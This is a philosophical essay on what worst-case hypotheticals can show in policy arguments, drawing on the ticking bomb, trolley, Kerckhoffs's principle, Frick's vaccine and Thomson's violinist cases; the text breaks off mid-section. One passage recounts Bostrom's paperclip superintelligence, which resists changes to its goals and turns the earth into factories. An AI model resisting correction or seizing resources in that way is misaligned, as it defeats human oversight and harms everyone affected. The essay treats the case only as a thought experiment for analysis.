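# What Worst-Case Hypotheticals Can and Cannot Establish in Policy Arguments

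## What a worst-case hypothetical is and what it is used to prove

A worst-case hypothetical is an imagined situation in which the stakes or an opponent's powers are extreme. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and politicians use them to argue about what governments and organisations should do.

The best-known worst-case hypothetical is probably the ticking bomb. A hidden bomb is about to go off, and thousands will die if it does. The terrorist who planted it is in custody, and her captors know that they can learn how to defuse it only by torturing her. The question is whether they may torture her. Brun (2017) gives roughly this version in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, citing a 1978 article by the philosopher Henry Shue.

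*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) introduced the trolley problem with a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its path.

Cryptography's worst case is an attacker who knows everything about a cipher except the key. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put the idea as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

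The newest of the four comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its programmers meant well but made a big mistake in designing its goals. It resists any attempt to change those goals, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

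### Thought experiments, stipulations and worst cases

All four are thought experiments. Brown and Stuart's *Thought Experiments* finds no consensus on a definition of that term, but wide agreement on the standard examples. It describes people setting up a situation in the imagination, observing what happens and trying to draw conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives a somewhat narrower account, in which a thought experiment seems to need a palpable element, something the thinker "sees" or "feels", so plain "what if" reasoning does not count. Brun objects that this would exclude the ticking bomb and the trolley whenever someone states them in a sentence or two. The wider sense is the useful one for policy arguments. In that sense, a thought experiment is an imagined situation that somebody describes in order to reach a conclusion by thinking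 it through. The theft of Kerckhoffs's cipher machine qualifies, even if nobody pictures the thief.

Brun also separates the steps of a thought experiment, which makes it easier to argue about. An author introduces a scenario and a question. A reader works through the scenario and reaches a result, for instance that the tram driver may steer towards the one man. Then someone draws a broader conclusion, for instance that the number of lives at stake counts morally. That last step needs at least one more premise, in this case that the difference in numbers is *why* steering is permissible. Authors often leave such premises unstated, and two people can agree about the driver but disagree about what follows.

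A case is stylized when its author reduces it to a few chosen features. Every description does this to some degree, and the selection suggests which features matter. Foot's workmen have no names or families, and she does not mention whether they had permission to be on the track. A stipulation is a fact that the author declares true and the reader may not question, such as the death of whoever is on the track. Foot remarked that in real life the man would have some chance of surviving, perhaps by clinging to the tunnel wall while the tram went past. She set that uncertainty aside because she wanted to know whether aiming at a death differs morally from merely foreseeing it, and a difference in how certain the death was would have confused the comparison.

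A worst-case hypothetical is a thought experiment with extreme stakes or an extreme opponent. The ticking bomb case has extreme stakes, the codebreaker case has an extreme opponent, and the paperclip maker case has both. The trolley case is the mildest of the four, and is included mainly because people argue from it in the same way. The word "worst" describes only part of such a case. The ticking bomb is a worst case in terms of how many people may die, but close to a best case in terms of what the interrogators know.

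Shue describes this second aspect with two terms adapted from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. She uses "abstraction" for leaving out things that are true of a situation and "idealization" for adding things that are false of it. Shue narrows both to changes that make the case look better than reality. In his usage, idealization adds favourable features that reality lacks, as when a commuter plans her journey assuming that every traffic light will be green. Abstraction leaves out unfavourable features that reality has, as when a family budgets for a holiday by adding up the flights and the hotel but forgets the meals. Kerckhoffs's attacker fits neither term in Shue's sense. The assumption that the attacker knows the whole system may well be false, since a real enemy may know much less. But it makes the designer's task harder, so a cipher that passes does not owe its success to the false assumption.

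### Six conclusions

People offer such cases in support of at least six different conclusions.

1. Something is possible. Bostrom's paperclip maker supports the claim that a very capable intellect could have a completely arbitrary goal.
2. A principle that people take to hold always has an exception. The case is then a counterexample, a single case that shows a claim about all cases to be false. If torture is permissible in the ticking-bomb case, it is false that torture is impermissible under all conditions whatsoever.
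3. A factor makes a moral difference. Foot set her tram driver beside a judge who can stop a riot, and save five hostages, only by having an innocent man executed. The exchange is one life for five in both cases, yet most people approve of steering and are appalled at the execution. Something other than the arithmetic must explain that, and Foot's own candidate was the difference between a duty to avoid injuring people and a duty to bring them aid.
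4. A safeguard holds against every attack of a stated kind. A cipher that withstands an enemy who has everything except the key also withstands an enemy who has less, provided the second enemy has no other advantage.
5. An outcome is likely enough to matter. Bostrom saw no good ground for giving a negligible probability to the arrival of superintelligence within the lifespan of some people then alive.
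6. A government or organisation should adopt a certain rule, or set up a certain institution. Laws that permit torture in emergencies and treaties that ban advanced AI are examples.

These conclusions need very different support. One coherent case may be enough to show that something is possible. One case may also be enough to establish an exception to a principle, although Brun qualifies this. He uses reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy that adjusts particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. On that method, a conflict between a case and a principle can be resolved by revising either the principle or the judgement about the case. Someone who is surer of the ban on torture than of her reaction to the bomb case may keep the ban and distrust her reaction.

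Isolating a factor requires at least two cases that differ in little else. The claim about the cipher depends on how extreme the case is, because the designer reasons that if the strongest attacker fails, all weaker ones will too. The designer still has to prove that the strongest one fails. The extremity of a case does not support a claim about likelihood. Bostrom based his view of the timing on growing hardware performance and the prospect of algorithms similar to those of the brain, and both would be just as relevant without the paperclip example.

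Justifying a policy takes even more argument, as Bostrom's own essay illustrates. The paperclip story may persuade a reader that a badly chosen goal could lead to catastrophe. Yet Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", rather than halting its development. He was thinking of other dangers, above all the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Superintelligence might remove that danger if it came first, but if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both in turn.

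The same divergence has since become a public dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts that AI might kill everyone and compares the choice to that of a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation, since people who forgo superintelligence will die anyway of age and disease. His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and ends ageing. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever

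(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Suppose instead that success would give people only 60 years. The same formula then puts the limit at one third.

The imagined catastrophe is the same in both calculations, and only the assumed benefit differs. The model also includes only people now alive, so a reader who cares about future generations can reject it outright. Someone who thinks doom is almost certain, as Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares do, could oppose the launch even using Bostrom's arithmetic. These disagreements are about probabilities, benefits and whose lives count, and a more vivid story about the catastrophe would not settle any of them.

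### Judging an act and choosing a rule

Drawing policy conclusions from hypotheticals is also difficult because in most of them the reader judges one act by one person, while a policy is a rule that many people will apply, on many occasions, without knowing all the facts. Rawls (1955) argues in *Two Concepts of Rules* that the reasons that justify a practice are different in kind from the reasons that justify an act under it. In his example, a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy had asked why people put other people in jail at all, the father would have talked about protecting good people from bad ones.

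Rawls used the distinction to answer a worst-case hypothetical. The philosopher E. F. Carritt had attacked utilitarianism, the view that the rightness of what people do depends on its consequences for general happiness, by imagining a wave of very cruel crimes in which the police can catch none of the criminals. Framing an innocent man and hanging him as an example might then be highly expedient, and Carritt argued that utilitarians would have to approve. Rawls replied by asking who would decide to hang the man, whether a judge, the legislature or a group of private citizens. Somebody must hold that authority, and the rules of the institution must specify who.

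Rawls designed an institution that he called "telishment". Senior judges, after consulting the police chief, the justice minister and a legislative committee, may arrange the conviction of an innocent man if they think this would serve society, but only during a wave of similar offences. As an institution, the proposal looks much worse than Carritt's single hanging. Rawls could see no obvious check on the officials and no way to limit the risks of such systematic deception. Citizens would not know whether a convict had been punished or telished, or whether to feel sorry for him, and they would wonder whether they might be next. He concluded that a utilitarian justification of telishment was most unlikely.

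Rawls's reply does not show that the one hanging, in exactly the circumstances Carritt described, would do more harm than good. His verdict on telishment is also a forecast, made without empirical evidence, about how officials and citizens would behave. But he did establish that anyone who argues from the act to the institution must explain who decides, on what evidence and with what checks, and that Carritt's story includes none of this.

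Uncertainty widens the gap, because the reader of a hypothetical knows the stipulated facts, while an official has only beliefs. Rawls cites Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, for the point that in a law about what a judge may do to a thief, "thief" has to mean a person whom the judge *believes* to be a thief. Running a red light on an empty road harms nobody, but a law that let drivers do so whenever they believed the road was empty would kill people, because some of them would be wrong. So a good rule may forbid an act that would have been right in a particular case.

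### Cases that are not evidence

Every case so far has served as a reason to believe something. Brun calls this the epistemic function of a thought experiment and distinguishes four other functions.

An illustrative case makes an idea easier to grasp without giving any reason to accept it. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer defended the principle that people ought to prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He then described a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and would only get muddy clothes by saving the child. Singer argued for the principle independently and used the pond only to show what the principle requires. Brun observes that Singer's later writings use the same pond rhetorically, to move readers to accept the idea.

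Heuristic cases help a thinker explore. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, repeatedly varied the story, for example by replacing the driver with a bystander at the switch, to find out which changes alter people's verdicts. Thinkers also use heuristic cases to look for situations in which two rival theories imply different answers. Even philosophers who doubt that imagined cases are evidence of anything can use them this way, because finding such a situation does not show which theory is right.

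Finally, some cases are part of a theory. In his later theory of justice, Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it or their natural strengths. The device models fair conditions for the choice, and assessing it requires assessing the theory. Brun does not discuss ciphers, but Kerckhoffs's attacker arguably also belongs here. Designers impose "the enemy knows the system" on their own work as a requirement, so finding an enemy who knows less does not refute it.

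One case can have several of these functions at once, or change function when another writer uses it. The clearest example is the ticking bomb, which a philosopher may use to show that torture could be permissible in some possible circumstance, or to refute the claim that it never is. Brun notes that people in politics and the media have also used it to campaign for torture. He accepts that a good argument should persuade, but objects when people present an illustrative or rhetorical case as if it were evidence. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, similarly attributes much of the poor usage to people taking a standard example out of the argument for which its author built it.

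When someone offers a case as evidence, Dowding applies two tests borrowed from experiments in social science. A case has internal validity if it is built so that the reader's verdict bears on the point at issue. It has external validity if a verdict that is right in the imagined case carries over to real ones.

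## How an imagined case can support a claim about the real world

Galileo's argument about falling stones is a famous example of learning about the real world by imagining. Aristotle had taught that heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones. In a dialogue Galileo published in 1638, his spokesman, Salviati, refutes this view without dropping anything, while Simplicio defends Aristotle. The argument, which *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* gives in translation, goes as follows.

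1. Simplicio agrees that any one body falling through any one medium has a fixed speed, which nature determines.
2. He also agrees that if someone joins a fast body to a slow one, the slow one will hold the fast one back and the fast one will hurry the slow one along.
3. Suppose that a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at a speed of four. If someone ties them together, the pair should fall at less than eight.
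4. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so on Aristotle's view it should fall at more than eight.

The pair cannot do both. Simplicio has to give something up, and the obvious candidate is the rule that heavier bodies fall faster.

It is less clear whether Galileo proved anything more. The philosopher James Robert Brown believes that the argument also establishes Galileo's own law that weight makes no difference to how fast a body falls. *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies* (Schrenk, 2004) contrasts this view with that of Simon Blackburn, who credits Galileo only with refuting Aristotle. Blackburn's view seems right. Galileo himself limited his conclusion to bodies of the same density. If speed depended on density instead of weight, a lump of lead tied to a lump of wood would have an intermediate density and could fall at an intermediate speed without contradiction.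 The imagined case therefore doesn't rule out a law based on density, and physicists had to watch real bodies fall to do that.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Galileo's argument used no new data, so philosophers have wondered how anyone could learn from it. Norton (2002), in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism*, answers that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument disguised as a picture or a story. Whatever it reveals about the world comes from what people already knew, with "no epistemic magic". The falling stones fit this account well because the four steps above already form an argument, and the second step draws on everyday experience, such as walking hand in hand with a small child.

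Norton also gives the clearest advice on when to distrust a case, which is to write out its argument and check whether a premise is false or a step does not follow. Sartori's *Putting the 'Experiment' back into the 'Thought Experiment'* (2023) objects that many successful thought experiments involve things nobody could observe, such as James Clerk Maxwell's demon, which sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones. Norton can rewrite the argument without the demon, but then it seems to be luck that physicists learned anything by thinking about one. Stuart's *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that by Norton's own standards the logical form of a thought experiment never justifies it in any deep sense. Stuart would judge thought experiments more as scientists judge laboratory work, by asking whether the experimenter has isolated the right factor, guarded against bias and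 looked for sources of error.

In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown takes the opposite view from Norton. He believes that in the best thought experiments the thinker grasps a law of nature directly, by something like seeing with the mind, and so gains knowledge that neither observation nor logic could have supplied. But people have been just as certain of things that turned out to be false. As Sartori points out, science can explain how and why our eyes make mistakes, but nobody has a comparable theory of seeing with the mind. Brown's account therefore gives readers little help deciding which cases to distrust. This is a serious drawback in policy arguments, where people on opposite sides often find their own verdicts obvious.

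Other accounts appeal to mental models. Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher of science, suggests that the thinker builds a model with the same spatial and causal relations as the real situation, then uses it to simulate what would happen. An imagined case would then be unreliable if the model lacked a relation that matters. But any two things are alike in countless ways, so the thinker has to know which similarities are relevant. For example, a model railway can reproduce the layout of the track accurately but still be useless for estimating braking distances.

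Timothy Williamson treats thought experiments as a use of everyday reasoning about what would happen if something were different, such as whether a glass would have broken if it had landed on the carpet. People suppose the change, keep everything else much as it is, and use their expectations to work out what would follow. Those expectations come largely from experience, so they should become less reliable as a case moves further from anything the thinker has experienced. For example, a head teacher can make a useful guess about what her pupils would do on a day without bells, but a much less useful one about pupils who could read minds.

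One can combine Norton's advice with Williamson's by writing out the premises and then asking whether anyone has the experience to judge them. But these accounts mostly concern facts, and policy cases usually include a moral verdict as well. Anyone who doubted Galileo could drop two stones from a tower, but there is no similar test for a verdict about killing one person to save five. So a moral case needs separate checks on what would happen and whether it would be right.

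### Knowing what is possible

*Core Imagination* (Boardman and Schoonen, 2025) uses developmental psychology to explain where some of these default expectations come from. Even infants expect solid objects not to pass through one another. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, babies of six and eight months watched a toy car roll down a ramp and behind a screen. They showed surprise when the car seemed to have passed through a block on the track behind the screen.

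Boardman and Schoonen argue that adult imagination inherits such expectations. Their example is a traveller who has locked her keys in her car and has a plane to catch in Amsterdam. She imagines hailing a taxi, taking a train or cycling, but not the keys teleporting into her pocket. Because imagination leaves out such events by default, it can give us knowledge of what is possible in everyday life.

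"Possible" has a narrow meaning here. If a father in IKEA says that a sofa can't fit into the living room, he means that it can't fit given the width of the doorway and the trouble the family is prepared to take. Pointing out that they could demolish a wall, or that quantum mechanics might allow the sofa to pass through it, doesn't refute him. Philosophers often use "possible" in a much wider sense, to cover anything that happens in at least one possible situation, however remote. Boardman and Schoonen leave open whether people can know much about such exotic possibilities.

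In policy arguments, speakers often describe a situation that is possible in the wide sense that it involves no contradiction. Listeners then assume it is possible in the narrow sense that it could arise with existing institutions, budgets and people. The first is usually easy to show, but the second is a factual claim that needs evidence.

People can also fail to imagine something that could happen. Boardman and Schoonen describe a man whose car has broken down and who does not consider taking a Ferrari to the airport, because he believes that his wife does not own one. If she had bought one that morning, he would overlook a real option. What people ordinarily imagine depends on their beliefs, which may be out of date, so if nobody in a ministry can picture some disaster, that is weak evidence that it cannot happen.

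### Validity inside and outside the case

Real experiments often have one of the two kinds of validity that Dowding borrows from social science but lack the other. Sartori cites the drug benoxaprofen, which did well in trials that included people of many ages but harmed patients in ordinary use, because most of those patients were old. A programme that taught mothers about nutrition had promising results in a region of India but failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law had more control over the food shopping. Both original results may have been correct for the people studied.

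Wilson (2014), in *Embracing complexity*, applies the same distinction to imagined cases in bioethics. He lists the ways in which such cases are simpler than life. Whoever writes the case decides which ethical question it raises and offers only a few choices. Each choice has its stated effect with certainty, or with exactly the stated probability, and nothing else of moral importance is happening. Many cases also involve at most five people at a time and have no past and no consequences for later policy.

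Wilson holds that an imagined case is internally valid only if readers can judge the point at issue confidently and without bias. Two cases meant to isolate one factor must also match in every other respect as readers imagine them, which is harder to ensure than making them match on paper. A case a few lines long leaves out almost every detail, and readers fill the gaps differently. Wilson follows the philosopher Jakob Elster in believing that this problem is worst in outlandish cases. In one such case, a man's arms reach from one end of India to the other. Readers have to decide for themselves whether he can feel a lorry driving over his wrist and what the law requires of someone with such arms.

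Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined seeds that drift through open windows, take root in the carpet and grow into people. Dowding similarly asks whether these people-plants are really people and whether they mix with the rest of us. Two readers who disagree about whether a householder is allowed to uproot one may simply be imagining different creatures.

Even when a case is realistic, readers may not imagine it as the author describes it. If an author writes that a doctor knows a patient will die by morning, some readers will accept this, but others will picture a doctor who is only probably right. Those readers are judging a risk of death, so their answers are little evidence about cases where death is certain.

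An internally valid case can still fail to be externally valid. Wilson describes two ways this can happen, one of which is a change in the moral context. Giving somebody pleasure is normally a reason in favour of an act, but it may be a reason against if the pleasure is a sadist's enjoyment of another person's pain. A simple case may correctly show what a factor does there without showing what it does when other factors are present. Philosophers who argue from trolley cases often need the stronger assumption that a factor that matters in one case matters in every case.

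The other failure occurs when the facts, including what causes what, differ between the imagined case and the real world. Wilson's example is Robert Nozick's theory of property, on which people are entitled to what they hold if someone first acquired it justly and every later transfer was legitimate. Actual property has passed through wars, slavery and colonial conquest. Nozick admitted that no one could use his theory to condemn a particular redistribution scheme unless it was clear that past injustice could not justify it, and he had no full account of how to put past injustice right. The nutrition programme failed in a similar way in Bangladesh, where the teaching may have been just as good but the people receiving it did not do the shopping.

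Dowding argues that false assumptions are more of a worry in moral philosophy than in physics because physicists can often correct for them. The law of the lever assumes a rigid beam and no friction, but an engineer who needs a more precise answer can add the friction back in and calculate the difference. Nobody knows how to calculate how much a moral verdict weakens when a patient's death is 70% likely instead of certain.

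### Frick's vaccine case

In 2016 Wilson developed this criticism using a case by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill 1,000,000 children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves them all with a lifelong limp. The second leaves 999,000 children completely healthy but does nothing for the other 1,000, who have a genetic peculiarity. We know who these children are, and they are certain to die.

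Frick contrasts this with a version in which nobody knows who will die. Each child who receives the second vaccine has a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting no protection. The expected number of deaths is still 1,000, and if the children's risks are independent, the actual number has about a 95% chance of falling between 940 and 1,060. Frick nevertheless thinks the second vaccine is easier to defend here, because we can tell each child that it was a good bet for him or her, which we could not tell the 1,000 identified children. The two cases are well designed for testing whether it matters that we can identify the victims in advance.

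Wilson doubts that verdicts about such a case carry over to real public health decisions. The most important thing the case leaves out is infection. Real viruses of this sort spread from child to child, and a vaccinated child who cannot catch the virus usually cannot pass it on. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, with each case infecting about 12 to 18 other people in a population with no immunity, yet outbreaks die out once roughly 95% of people are immune. In Frick's case 99.9% of the children would be immune, so even with a virus as contagious as measles, the average infected child would infect about 0.015 others. Most of the 1,000 "doomed" children would never be exposed to the virus, as long as the vaccine blocked transmission and they did not all live in the same place.

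Frick's story also leaves out most of what makes an epidemic hard to manage. Health officials do not know at the start how deadly a virus is, how well a vaccine works or exactly whom it will fail, and they change course as data come in. They also have more than two options. If they knew which 1,000 children were at risk, they could isolate them, try to treat them or try to make a small batch of the first vaccine. Parents can also refuse to have their children vaccinated. If a government announced that it had chosen to let 1,000 named children die, more parents might well distrust its vaccine, which would affect how far the virus spread.

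Frick could repair the case by stipulating that all the children have already caught the virus, or that it does not spread between people. The second stipulation is true of some real diseases, such as tetanus, a bacterial disease that people usually catch through wounds and that does not pass from person to person. Frick may also set the facts as he likes, because his purpose was to test a moral theory about how to distribute risk. But the repaired case is about tetanus-like diseases. Anyone who wants to apply its verdict to measles or influenza has to argue that it holds for them too, which the word "vaccine" makes easy to forget.

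### How far-fetched can a case be?

Frick's case is less outlandish than many in moral philosophy. *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments* (Walsh, 2020) uses Elster's distinction between conceivabilists, who will test a theory on any case they can conceive, and realists, who accept only cases that could plausibly occur in the world as it is.

Some realists argue that other worlds are irrelevant because moral principles exist to guide action in this one. Kathleen Wilkes made a similar point about thought experiments on personal identity. Elster doubts that moral intuition works properly on outlandish cases. Jonathan Dancy worries, among other things, that changing one feature of the world may alter the importance of others that the author meant to hold fixed. Michael Davis objects to the use of imaginary cases as evidence and wants to limit it.

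Frances Kamm defends the use of imagined cases, arguing that real cases seldom contain only the factors that a philosopher wants to weigh against each other. To compare two factors, it makes sense to construct a case that contains those two and little else. Derek Parfit went further and held that "even an impossibility may provide a test for our moral principles". One reply to Davis is that people often know what would happen under unrealistic assumptions and can judge it well. For example, they can judge whether an invisible man may steal without believing in invisibility.

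In *Unhinged Frames*, Thaler (2018) looks for a middle position. He thinks political theorists should help their fellow citizens judge real problems, and he accepts imaginary cases that do so. A useful case has to engage the reader's imagination and reflect the key features of the real problem. It must describe something "possible for us, here and now", not just possible in some world or other.

Thaler's main example of a bad case comes from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, who defends a right to torture in self-defence. Steinhoff imagined a woman who is being strangled and saves her life by forcing sex on her attacker, because a medicine she is using happens to be lethal to him. Thaler objects that no real rape is an act of self-defence, so the story cannot help anyone judge real rapes and may damage the judgement of people who already understand what rape is. He thinks the ticking bomb fails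 his test too, although it looks more realistic. He also wants any imagined case about torture to keep the tortured person's suffering in view, and he knows of no case in the literature that meets his conditions.

Dowding argues that critics of imaginary cases in general must specify which use of a case they are attacking. He distinguishes five uses: illustrating a claim, drawing an analogy with a real problem, comparing two cases, testing a general theory and displaying a structure. A flaw that ruins a case for one use may be harmless for another. If some readers reject the verdict, their disagreement barely weakens a case that only illustrates a principle, but it seriously weakens an argument for a universal moral truth that rests on that verdict.

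David Estlund's story of two surgeons shows how little realism a structural case needs. One surgeon can cut a patient open and the other can sew her up. If both do their part, the outcome has value α, and if neither does, it has value 0. If only one acts, the patient suffers for nothing, and the outcome has value β, where

α > 0 > β.

Neither surgeon should act unless the other will. That result applies to any two parties who face the same pattern of payoffs, so it is irrelevant that real hospitals have managers to organise their surgeons. But Dowding thinks that the more fantastic a story is, the less anyone can trust the verdict, and that a case which stipulates certainty does not carry over to the actual world, where nothing is certain.

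Dowding's distinction also shows what Thaler's objection to Steinhoff depends on. Steinhoff was arguing against people who hold that torture is wrong in every possible case, so a single remote counterexample is enough if readers accept his verdict about it and his comparison between rape and torture. Thaler doubts that many would. That objection is fair, but it doesn't concern realism. His complaint about realism applies only if political theory must always help people decide what to do. Thaler believes it must, but G. A. Cohen held that political philosophy asks what we should think even when the answer makes no practical difference. Readers who agree with Cohen have no reason to accept Thaler's criterion of realism, as Thaler more or less concedes.

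Thaler's test works well on one of Walsh's examples of an argument about what to do. Legislators are debating whether the state may lock people up without trial, and somebody brings up imaginary people who enjoy being locked up. The test rightly excludes them, because the law would apply to people who hate being locked up. Walsh excludes them too, although he might admit them to a debate about general moral principles.

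The test works badly on Thomson's best-known case, from 1971. You wake up in a hospital bed connected to a famous violinist, unconscious with a fatal kidney disease. The Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you disconnect yourself before then. Thomson thought that staying would be kind, but that you had no duty to stay.

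Nothing like Thomson's violinist case has ever happened, and it is hardly possible today. She could still use it to challenge the inference from "the foetus is a person with a right to life" to "abortion is wrong". The violinist is plainly a person with a right to life, so if you may disconnect yourself from him anyway, the inference needs a further premise. The case does not settle the morality of abortion, and Thomson did not claim that it did. Because you are kidnapped in the story, it is closer to pregnancy after rape than to pregnancy after consensual sex, for which she offered other stories.

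Thaler could answer that the violinist case keeps a real feature of pregnancy, since one person's body is keeping another alive. That is a good answer, but it relies on the resemblance, and the requirement that the case be possible here and now adds nothing to it. A better test would be whether the conclusion depends on any fact that the story has changed. A story in which people enjoy prison fails this test, because whether they enjoy it matters a great deal to whether imprisoning them is wrong. The violinist case passes, because whether a right to life includes a right to use somebody else's kidneys doesn't depend on whether music lovers kidnap people.

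The facts of the "here and now" also change quickly. Walsh discusses an imaginary world in which incubators gestate human foetuses from start to finish, so that a mother has no more claim than a father to decide whether gestation should continue. He is right that this cannot settle who should decide today. But a parliament preparing for such incubators would have to consider that world before anyone had built one.

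### Moving between simple and rich cases

Wilson's remedy for bioethics is to treat a simple case as one stage in a longer process. He draws a rough parallel with medicine, where policymakers once assumed that discoveries in basic science would lead to treatments more or less automatically. Many did not, and researchers began to study the stages in between.

| Stage | Medicine | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
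| 1 | Basic science | Moral theory with no attempt to apply it |
| 2 | Proof that a treatment could work in principle | Judging what to do in a thought experiment |
| 3 | Trials under idealised conditions | Judging what to do in simplified but fairly realistic cases |
| 4 | Trials in ordinary clinics | Judging what to do, all things considered, in real situations |
| 5 | Changes in medical practice | Changes in policy |

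Wilson expects that a moral conclusion, like a drug, can succeed at one stage of testing and fail at the next. He also wants what people learn from complicated cases to change the simple cases they construct. He presents the scheme as a first attempt and gives no rule for deciding when a case is detailed enough to act on.

Frick's vaccine case shows how the process might go. Once the story includes infection again, the 1,000 children whom the vaccine cannot help are no longer certain to die, because their chances depend on how many other parents vaccinate their children. That suggests a new simple case, in which a healthy child can accept a small risk from a vaccine to protect a classmate for whom no vaccine works. Do the healthy child's parents owe the classmate that much? The question could not arise in Frick's original story, because the children in it had no effect on one another, but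 it does arise in real schools, where some children with weakened immune systems cannot safely receive certain vaccines and rely on the immunity of the children around them.

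## The ticking bomb as an argument against an absolute ban on torture

The philosopher Michael Walzer published an early version of the ticking bomb in 1973. As McMahan recounts in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, a political leader must decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel who "knows or probably knows" where his side has hidden several bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within 24 hours. The leader gives the order, although he believes that torture is always wrong. Walzer was interested in how politics can force people to do wrong, a problem he called "dirty hands". McMahan knows of nobody who objected to the example at the time.

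Later versions had higher stakes and less uncertainty. In Shue's 1978 article, a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in the middle of Paris, and there is no time to evacuate anyone. Shue opposed torture but conceded that he could not call it impermissible in a case exactly like that. In the columnist Charles Krauthammer's 2005 defense of torture, the bomb is in New York and will kill a million people in an hour. Krauthammer also stipulated that the captive knows where the bomb is, while Walzer had allowed that the captive might only "probably" know.

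The idea is older than any of these articles. Jean Lartéguy used it in *Les Centurions*, his 1960 novel about French paratroopers, and Scheppele's *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* cites a version by the legal scholar Charles Black in which an atom bomb is ticking somewhere in a city. According to the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, the politicians Boris Johnson and Theresa May both invoked ticking bombs before a British parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture.

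### One case against a universal claim

Philosophers mostly use the case to refute the claim that torture is always morally wrong. The argument is short.

1. In the ticking-bomb case, it is permissible to torture the bomber.
2. If there is an absolute moral ban on torture, torture is never permissible.
3. So there is no absolute moral ban on torture.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. The second only states what "absolute" means, so the dispute is about the first.

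The ticking bomb would refute an absolute ban even if it were the only permissible case of torture in history, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all prime numbers are odd.

Critics often object that real interrogators never know as much as the captors in the story, so real torture is never permissible. Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, replies that this misunderstands the story's conditions. Together they are meant to be *sufficient* to make torture permissible, but nobody has shown that they are *necessary*, so torture might still be permissible when some of them are not met. The case does not show that it is permissible when the captors are less than certain, however, so people who want to torture more widely need a further argument. Allhoff accepts that the case does not by itself license what American interrogators were doing at Guantánamo Bay.

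Whether a ticking-bomb case must be realistic to refute an absolute ban on torture depends on what the ban covers. *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld, 2008) distinguishes several kinds of absolutist. Some hold that torture is wrong in this and every other possible world. Others hold that it is always wrong in this world and are not concerned with other worlds. A third group holds that it is wrong in every case we can realistically imagine, but might allow it in cases so unlikely that they are not worth discussing. Any coherent case can refute the first view if torture would be permissible in it. To refute the second, the case must also be possible in our world, and to refute the third, it must have a realistic chance of occurring.

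Allhoff denies that anyone can draw a principled line between the possible worlds a moral theory must cover and the ones it may ignore. But some cases can fall clearly on one side of a vague line. For example, 45°C is hot, even though no exact temperature separates a warm day from a hot one. Mayerfeld can defend his ban if he can show that the ticking bomb is clearly unrealistic, even if he can't say exactly where the unrealistic cases begin.

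McMahan also gives a real counterexample. In 2008 the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who wanted to write about waterboarding, had himself waterboarded by professionals who train American soldiers to resist torture. McMahan argues that if torture is absolutely wrong, what those professionals did was unjustifiable even though Hitchens consented. This is a good objection to a carelessly worded ban, but absolutists can easily restate theirs to cover only torture against a person's will. That change does not answer the ticking bomb case, because the bomber does not consent.

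### Realists and clarificationists

Thaler divides defenders of the ticking bomb hypothetical into "realists" and "clarificationists". Realists, such as the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, think such situations are rare but do occur, and they use the hypothetical to attack the ban in law and public policy. Clarificationists use it to find out what morality permits, and readily admit that real cases are messier. Thaler puts Allhoff and McMahan in the second group, together with Frances Kamm and Uwe Steinhoff.

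The two groups are vulnerable to different objections. If historians found that no interrogator had ever faced a ticking bomb, that would seriously weaken Dershowitz's argument but not Allhoff's, because Allhoff takes no position on whether such cases occur.

Clarificationists have to defend their verdicts instead. Kamm, as Thaler describes her method, assumes that our moral intuitions stay reliable even in very strange imaginary cases, and she uses such cases partly to work out what torture is. McMahan, who also wants to strip out distracting details, suggests that if most people "from a variety of cultures" agreed about a well-matched pair of cases, that would be some evidence for a moral principle. Thaler replies that no clarificationist has seriously tried to find out whether people from different cultures agree about torture.

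### Why the bomber may be the one to suffer

Many people who accept the first premise would probably justify it by weighing one man's pain against thousands of deaths. McMahan thinks this explanation is wrong and that the huge death toll hides the right one.

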